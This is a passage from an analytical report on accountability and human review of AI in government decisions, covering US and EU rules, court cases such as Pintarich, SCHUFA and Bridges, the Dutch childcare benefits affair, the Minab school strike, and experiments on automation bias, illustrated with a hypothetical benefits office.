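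In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, defended this reasoning in more detail. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the office told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. The office argued that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied the decision's "own justification". It wanted to reassure agencies that it considered "overly cautious".

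Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion because an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job, even though an official makes the appointment. Anex-Ries also pointed out that labeling a use high-impact doesn't prohibit it, which the personnel office acknowledges.

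The personnel office has a point about officials who reach their own view, but an agency normally has to classify a system before it can see whether they do. If caseworkers at the benefits office only glance at a file before they stop a payment, the flag is the basis for the decision, whatever is written on the form. An agency that has classified the system as not high-impact can also skip the monitoring that might reveal this. It would be safer to keep the high-impact label until a pilot shows that staff regularly reach their own conclusions.

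The Small Business Administration had nobody in a position to settle a dispute over a model it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its inspector general thought the use was high-impact, but its managers said it wasn't, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was missing from the inventory, and the agency had never convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to get the board working.

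### European duties on public bodies

The EU's AI Act puts comparable duties into law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. This would probably cover the benefits office's flags. A supplier can argue that a system does only preparatory work and so falls outside the category, but not if the system profiles individuals.

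Under Article 26, a body that deploys a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national regulator. Public authorities must also register their use of most such systems.

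Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The body then notifies the regulator of the results.

Neither article requires an internal board with the power to refuse, and a public body doesn't have to wait for the regulator's approval after it submits the assessment. But the regulator can intervene later, which gives Europeans an external authority with legal powers. The US safeguards rest on an executive memorandum, which a later administration could replace, as M-25-21 replaced its Biden-era predecessor.

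The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, so they probably don't bind the benefits office yet. It would still be sensible for an office planning a long deployment to do the assessment now, since changing the system later is likely to cost more.

### A committee that has never refused anything

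Suppose the benefits office's panel has every formal power and has approved every proposal it has seen. It may still be reviewing them properly. If one proposal in ten is unfit, a panel that catches every unfit proposal has about a 35% chance of approving all of its first ten, but only about a 1.5% chance of approving all of its first 40. A long run of approvals is therefore reason to suspect that the panel is missing unfit proposals, unless the proposals are unusually good.

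A panel that never refuses a proposal may still be working well, because staff may drop or repair weak proposals that they expect it to reject. The office can check this by reading the panel's record for conditions it imposed, tests it sent back and proposals that teams withdrew. If no proposal has ever changed because of the panel, its power to refuse probably has no effect in practice. The office could also submit a dummy proposal with an essential test missing and see whether anybody notices.

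Refusals don't prove good oversight either, because a panel could turn down harmless drafting tools to look tough while approving the system a minister wants. The office should look at how the panel handled its riskiest cases.

### A reviewer who reports to the project's sponsor

Suppose the reviewer had no part in building the flagging system but works for the director who is sponsoring it. The reviewer would meet OMB's independence requirement for an impact assessment, which requires only that they belong to the agency and stay out of development. Yet the director sets their workload, writes their appraisal and may decide on their promotion. The reviewer might still object, but an institution shouldn't have to depend on their courage to do so.

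The same difficulty can arise at the top, with the chief AI officers who can waive safeguards. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, another federal technology news site, describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". The Treasury's officer is outside the IRS and so has some distance from its projects. But a chief AI officer who has personally promoted a system in their own agency may be the person who most wants it to succeed, and so may not be impartial when asked to waive a safeguard for it.

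Complete separation has drawbacks, because an outsider may not understand the work and may struggle to get the evidence. The benefits office could keep its knowledgeable reviewer but have someone other than the sponsor appraise their performance, and let them take objections directly to the head of the office. If everyone in a small school reports to the head teacher, the school could borrow a reviewer from another school or the education authority. If the sponsor can still overrule the reviewer without anyone else's agreement, the review is only advice, and someone else has to hold the power to refuse.

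## Decision responsibility: who decides when a system advises

Decision responsibility is the legal authority to decide a case, together with the duty to give reasons for the decision. Someone at the benefits office must have this responsibility each time the office decides whether a claimant keeps their money. The panel that can switch off the office's flagging system does not make those decisions.

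### What AI can pull apart

A caseworker who investigates a claim unaided and stops the payment has legal authority to do so, usually delegated from someone senior. Their judgement produces the outcome, they can explain it because they know what persuaded them, and it is fair to blame them if they were careless. Authority, judgement, explanation and blame so often belong to the same person that people rarely separate them, but a system that flags claims can shift some of them away from the caseworker without shifting the rest.

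| | Caseworker working unaided | Caseworker who confirms nearly every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to decide | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Influence on the outcome | Caseworker | Mostly the model and whoever set its threshold |
| Ability to give reasons | Caseworker | Split between the caseworker, who knows the file, and the supplier, who knows the model |
| Liability to blame | Caseworker and office | Caseworker and office, perhaps also the supplier |

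Workload affects how much caseworkers can use their authority to decide. If two caseworkers shared the 2,000 monthly flags and did nothing else, each would have about nine minutes per file. They would keep all their legal authority but have little chance to use it.

### The argument from the signature

Institutions can defend an advisory system with a short argument:

1. An official approves every outcome before it takes effect.
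2. Whoever approves an outcome decides it.
3. Whoever decides an outcome is responsible for it.
4. So the official is responsible, and there is no accountability gap.

The argument often works. A doctor who studies a scan, considers the software's suggestion and reaches a diagnosis on the evidence has made the decision and should answer for it. But each of the argument's premises can be false, and courts in Australia, the EU and Britain have dealt with cases that test them.

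### A letter that nobody read

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer who received the case had the authority to do so but wrongly believed that such a large sum needed a senior colleague's approval.

After some phone calls, the officer keyed a few details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it to borrow money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error and refused to cancel most of the interest.

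In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the tax office's letter naturally read as a full settlement. But two of them held that the office had never decided to cancel the interest. They said such a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

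Justice Kerr dissented, comparing the case to an officer signing a dictated letter without checking it for errors, when it contains one. Kerr argued that an agency should not be able to disown such a letter when the recipient had no reason to doubt it. Kerr also thought that the expectation of human thought behind every decision was becoming "an artefact of the past". Some Australian statutes already treat a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

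The case involved only a letter template, but the letter carried an official's name although no official had checked it, and the taxpayer bore the cost. A claimant might try to use the majority's reasoning against the benefits office, arguing that nobody validly decided to stop a payment if the system generated the letter and nobody considered the case. That argument is uncertain, because the majority accepted that its test may not suit every issue.

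### A score that settled the outcome

An official can also read the file, approve the result and still have almost no influence on it. This problem arose in a German case about credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

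EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a credit score that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced for a lender. If the score was only preparation for the lender's decision, these rules would not apply to SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

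The judges were worried that otherwise nobody would give OQ an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain it as a decision. The lender might have had that duty but generally wouldn't have known how the score was calculated.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, noted that the ruling depends heavily on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling would be harder to apply to a lender that often approved people with low scores. It also concerned two separate companies, whereas the benefits office both runs the model and employs the caseworkers, so the ruling applies to the office only by analogy.

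Suppose the caseworkers stop payment on 1,960 of the 2,000 flags. This 98% agreement rate doesn't prove the model is deciding, because the flags might be very accurate. The office would also need to know how often caseworkers reject wrong flags, and experiments on reviewers give some reason to worry that they don't reject enough of them.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts. Parliament has since set its own test in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or behaviour.

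If a significant decision is solely automated, the institution must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government as calling the new rules a "more permissive framework".

These safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026. They don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the result, as Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. An office that exaggerates its caseworkers' role could therefore deprive claimants of rights they should have. Claimants would normally still have their ordinary appeal, and the official would remain under the *Tameside* duty in English law to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant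 information.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, if a hospital system sorts incoming patients by urgency and sets their place in the queue without meaningful human involvement, that is an automated decision, even though a doctor will presumably treat each patient later.

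The benefits office could make this mistake. Its caseworkers might genuinely decide whose payments to stop while the model alone selected which 2,000 people to investigate. If an investigation affects people significantly enough, the selection would need its own safeguards.

According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Those conditions are necessary but probably not enough, because a caseworker who has nine minutes per file and doesn't know why the model flagged it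 could meet both.

Parliament set a lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. On that wording, a decision seems not to count as entirely automated even if nobody ever uses the opportunity.

It may take some time to settle what "meaningful" requires. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Court rulings may also be slow to come. *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), from the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, observes that people have brought very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK in the past ten years.

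### A duty that stayed with the police

If the caseworkers study each file and reach their own conclusions, they are responsible for those conclusions, but other people may still have something to answer for.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. The software compared faces in a camera feed with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the chief constable to court. He had been near the cameras twice but was not on the watchlist.

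In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that human review of facial recognition matches did not satisfy the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public, and the lower court had given weight to this check. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the duty concerns how an authority adopts a policy, and added that people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

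The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer refused to release its training data for reasons of commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this refusal might be understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of a "non-delegable" duty.

A constable from the force reviewed 290 alerts and found that 82 were correct. Of the alerts for women, 82% were wrong, compared with 66% for men, though some of the false alerts for women involved two people with unusually generic faces. The constable saw no sign of bias, but the system deleted the images of everyone who passed without an alert, so nobody could compare the error rates with the mix of people it had scanned.

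The judges found that the force had broken the law by failing to make reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased, though they noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. They also rejected the idea that a trial deserves more leniency, since gathering this information may be even more important before or during a trial. US federal policy, by contrast, exempts some pilots from its minimum safeguards.

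Bridges also won because the police had too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist, and because their data protection assessment was deficient. The court still considered the use proportionate, and granted only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully.

A police officer who stops the wrong person on a system's advice may have to answer for that stop, while the police force answers for adopting the software without checking it. The argument that whoever signs a decision is responsible for it leaves out the force's share.

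### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the claimant loses their home and nobody answers for it. Scholars have described several ways this can happen.

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which Bovens later took up. Thompson wanted to ask what each individual had caused and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected the shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and he did not conclude that nobody is responsible, even when each person's contribution looks small and reasonable.

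The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly blame people only for what they can sufficiently control and foresee. Matthias held that if a model learns a pattern its makers and operators could not have predicted, none of them deserves the blame for the result. This gap could arise even if one person had built and run the entire system, whereas Thompson's problem arises only when many people are involved, with or without a machine.

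In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator is wrongly blamed for a failure they had little control over. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The caseworker who had nine minutes to check the file could easily be blamed in this way.

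In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist and writer Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a policy or system makes the decision and the staff whom the public can reach have no power to change it. When a claimant complains, helpline staff may agree that the decision is absurd, but the complaint never reaches anyone who could correct it. A rule book can create this problem as well as AI can, and Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, created it for large numbers of people.

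These diagnoses require different remedies. A record of who chose what would help with the problem of many hands, but not with an error that nobody could have foreseen. It could make a crumple zone worse if it named only the caseworker. Fixing an accountability sink requires a way for complaints to reach someone with the power to act on them.

### Whether institutions can close the gaps

Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, argued in 2015 that complex machines do not inevitably create responsibility gaps. Whether a gap appears depends on how people arrange to hold each other responsible, and they can choose different arrangements.

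A strong reply to Matthias is that an institution still chooses to deploy a system whose behavior it can't predict, and it can answer for that choice. We don't excuse a hospital for neglecting its equipment just because it couldn't foresee which patient would be injured. The reasoning in *Bridges* is similar, since the police had to answer for failing to investigate possible bias in the software, whether or not it was biased.

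The police also seem to have fixed one of the problems the case exposed. New Law Journal reports that a Divisional Court has since upheld police use of live facial recognition because clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed its deployment. The software may also have improved, but that was not the reported reason for the ruling.

Johnson's reply has limits. A legislature can ensure that somebody answers for an error that was nobody's fault by making the benefits office compensate the claimant. But this doesn't make anyone blameworthy, so Matthias could still be right about moral blame in the rare case where the institution took every reasonable precaution.

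Institutions may also assign responsibility badly, because those with the most bargaining power can pass it to others. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deploying organisations, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

Before it turns on the flags, the benefits office can at least assign responsibility according to what each person controls. The caseworker should answer for how they read the file, the owner for the threshold, and whoever sets staffing for the time caseworkers have. The office itself should owe the claimant reasons and, if it was wrong, repayment. It could also require caseworkers to write their reasons from the evidence in the file, without relying on the flag. If they can't, the payment should continue.

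### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article by an open opponent of the Trump administration, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other estimates go as high as 175.

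The Pentagon began investigating the strike on a school in Iran in March and interviewed service members involved, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. US lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

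Public accounts of the cause therefore come from the press. According to Erfan, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. This is a weaker claim than the newsletter's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings.

Palantir supplies Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system that, according to Newsweek, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude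 had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

Amodei's description of how the military uses the system is not evidence about who approved this target. Even if an officer with the proper authority did approve it, that would support only the first premise of the signature argument, because the officer may not have known that the imagery was old or had time to ask. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the average is little evidence of how long anyone spent on the school.

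If the press accounts are right, this looks most like a problem of many hands, with responsibility shared by whoever failed to update the intelligence, whoever cut the staff and whoever relied too much on the system. Blaming only the approving officer could create a moral crumple zone, and blaming "AI" could let the people who made those choices escape responsibility. Matthias's responsibility gap fits the reported facts poorly, because people can foresee that old imagery will lead to mistakes.

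Congress is a forum in Bovens' sense, but it can't judge an explanation it hasn't received. To decide who should answer for the strike, lawmakers would need to know who approved the target, what that person could see and who was supposed to keep the intelligence up to date.

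## Human review: whether staff can catch the system's errors

At the hypothetical benefits office, human review is the only safeguard against claimants losing their income because of a wrong flag. How well it protects them depends on how many wrong flags the caseworkers catch.

### Two reviewers and 2,000 flags

Suppose that 400 of the office's 40,000 monthly claims are wrong. The system flags 300 of them, along with 1,700 claims that are correct.

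| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Correct claims | 1,700 | 37,900 | 39,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

The system sorts 95.5% of claims correctly, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But only 15% of the claims it flags are actually wrong. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even though the system flags only 4% of correct claims, these false flags far outnumber the true ones.

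A caseworker might need 20 minutes to check a flag properly by reading the file, comparing it with other records and perhaps phoning the claimant. At that rate, checking 2,000 flags a month would take about 667 hours. Each reviewer has 120 hours a month after leave, meetings and other work, so the office would need six reviewers. It has two, which leaves about seven minutes per flag.

If reviewers confirm all 300 true flags but clear only half of the false ones, 850 people will wrongly lose their payment each month, and almost three-quarters of the payments the office stops will be ones it owed. Even if reviewers clear 95% of the false flags, 85 people a month will wrongly lose their payment.

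With these numbers, a 98% agreement rate would be a bad sign, because reviewers who made no mistakes would confirm only 15% of the flags.

The office could hire four more reviewers, or have the system pass on only the 720 highest-scoring flags, which two people can check properly. It could also keep paying every claimant until a reviewer has fully checked their case. It would then pay some wrong claims for longer, but the office would bear the cost of its own understaffing, which gives its managers a reason to fix it.

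### What else a reviewer needs

Reviewers also need to know why the system flagged a claim. A reason such as "Declared income differs from the employer's record for March" gives them something to check. If they see only a score of 87, they have to search the whole file for anything odd, and they will find something in most files.

Staff need enough skill to tell an unusual claim from a wrong one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. Workers who had earlier expressed scepticism about AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

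Reviewers must have the authority to clear a flag themselves, and clearing it shouldn't take more work than confirming it. In the same experiment, half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The benefits office couldn't count on the same balance, because 85% of its flags are wrong and reluctance to reject them would do much more harm than good. If reviewers have to write reasons, it should therefore be for confirming a flag, not for clearing one.

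Managers can also penalize staff for overriding the system. If a caseworker gets into trouble for clearing a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, but never for confirming a false flag, confirming flags is the safe choice.

Finally, reviewers need a way to refer cases they can't settle, for example to a specialist in self-employed income. Legara and colleagues include these referrals in their readiness framework, and warn that review becomes "nominal" without qualified staff and clear authority to override the system.

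### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning risk model that scored applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to staff for review. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewers knew the model had rated a family as high risk but received no information about why. They therefore couldn't tell when nationality had raised a score, and couldn't discount its effect.

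The authority suspended families' benefits during investigations and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small shortfall in the parents' own contribution. It could also refuse a normal repayment plan if officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

The model was only one cause of the harm. The authority had begun harshly recovering payments years before the model existed, and investigators also treated parents as suspects because they had used a particular childcare agency. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019. Well-informed reviewers could have spared many families an investigation, but they could not have changed what the authority demanded from a family once it found a mistake.

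The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law and criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed people, and warned that it could happen again.

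The state has promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognises as a victim. It has also cancelled many of their debts and set up payments for their children. By early 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised about 40,000 of them. Parents who lost more than €30,000 can claim the difference, but many have waited years for a decision.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

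Even reviewers with enough time and information may use a system's advice badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A caseworker with this bias might confirm a flag despite a payslip that clears the claimant. They might also overlook one of the 100 wrong claims the system missed, because no flag appeared.

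Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it when it doesn't. A caseworker might clear a false flag on a claimant with a Dutch surname and confirm an identical one on a claimant with a Moroccan surname. Staff may also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that staff are reviewing well.

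In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested the first two biases in the Netherlands. Participants made employment decisions about school teachers and were given a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

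In the first two studies, with 1,509 participants in total, people did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. This is evidence against special trust in machines, though people could still have trusted both too much. The second study found selective adherence, meaning that participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm made no significant difference.

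The third study tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, and found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no pre-scandal results for civil servants to compare.

### Experiments with newer systems

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a Los Angeles experiment that comes closest to the work of the benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set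 the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers in the control group, who had no chatbot, got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% accurate) did 8 percentage points better, and those with the most accurate (96–100%) did 27 points better. But wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on the questions they found easiest on their own. A chatbot can thus raise average accuracy while harming clients whose questions the caseworker would otherwise have answered correctly.

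The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions they scored 22% alone and 65% with a chatbot that was always right. Copying its answers would have given them 100%. As a group, they trusted the chatbot both too much and too little, which suggests that their main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones. These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, so staff with the files and rules in front of them might do better.

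Doctors have similar trouble. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, which suggests that a training course is weak protection against AI errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't establish whether the doctors would have done better without it.

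*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how medical experts use AI advice in pathology, including under time pressure. The experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. Since the AI was often right, the rate must have been higher among assessments where its advice was wrong. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon right answers more often, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

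### The European Commission's discrimination experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human review prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

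A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

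Yet the discriminatory AI changed the results. Professionals working alone had somewhat favoured women, but those using the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the influence of nationality. Reviewers who reject much of a system's advice can evidently still be influenced by its bias, so the benefits office shouldn't treat frequent overrides as a sign that its flags are harmless.

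In follow-up interviews, 13 participants discussed how they made such choices. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". This conclusion is notable because the Lab is part of the European Commission, which proposed the EU's AI Act, and the Act relies on human oversight as one of its safeguards.

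### Evidence from real offices

People may behave differently when real families are involved. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years.

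The researchers found only two instances where caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score. The teams took notice of very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to a family's history.

This is good evidence against the idea that officials automatically defer to a number. But these caseworkers discussed each report as a team, on camera, with a tool that was new to them. Two reviewers with seven minutes per flag work under very different conditions. *Routinized Deference*, a 2025 working paper on child protection across the United States, argues that staff under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation. It compares places before and after they adopted screening algorithms. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations,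 but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The explanation is less certain than the finding, because national case data can't show what any caseworker was thinking.

Staff can also respond to a prediction in ways its designers didn't plan. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, in order to direct more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed how they spent their effort, but not in the intended way.

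Studies probably disagree partly because their participants differed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online crowdworkers with no stake in the task, while all four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is a reason for institutions to be cautious about applying crowdworker results to their own staff. But the pathologists and the Los Angeles caseworkers knew their fields and still followed wrong advice, so expertise isn't a reliable safeguard.

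### Green's case against relying on review

Many governments allow risky systems on condition that a person reviews the output. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents of this kind and argued that the condition can make matters worse. (By "human oversight" Green means a person's judgement on a particular output, which is human review.)

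Evidence indicates that people can't reliably catch an AI system's errors. Police officers in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning doesn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong advice more.

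Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard legitimises the flawed algorithms it was meant to restrain, because it reassures legislators and the public about systems they might otherwise reject. It also shifts the blame for harm from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line reviewer.

Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score has to influence sentences in order to improve them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway.

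Green also argues that if officials must override an algorithm often, the institution should fix it or stop using it. By that standard, the benefits office should scrap its system, because 85% of its flags are wrong. This seems too strict. The other 15% of flagged claims do contain errors, compared with about 1% of claims picked at random, so the flags can help caseworkers choose which files to open. But Green is right that such a system should not be used to stop payments after only a hurried check.

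Other replies question how bad reviewers are. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. That study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), also cites research suggesting that people rely less blindly on a system when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. The Colorado transcripts, which appeared after Green's article, provide similar evidence.

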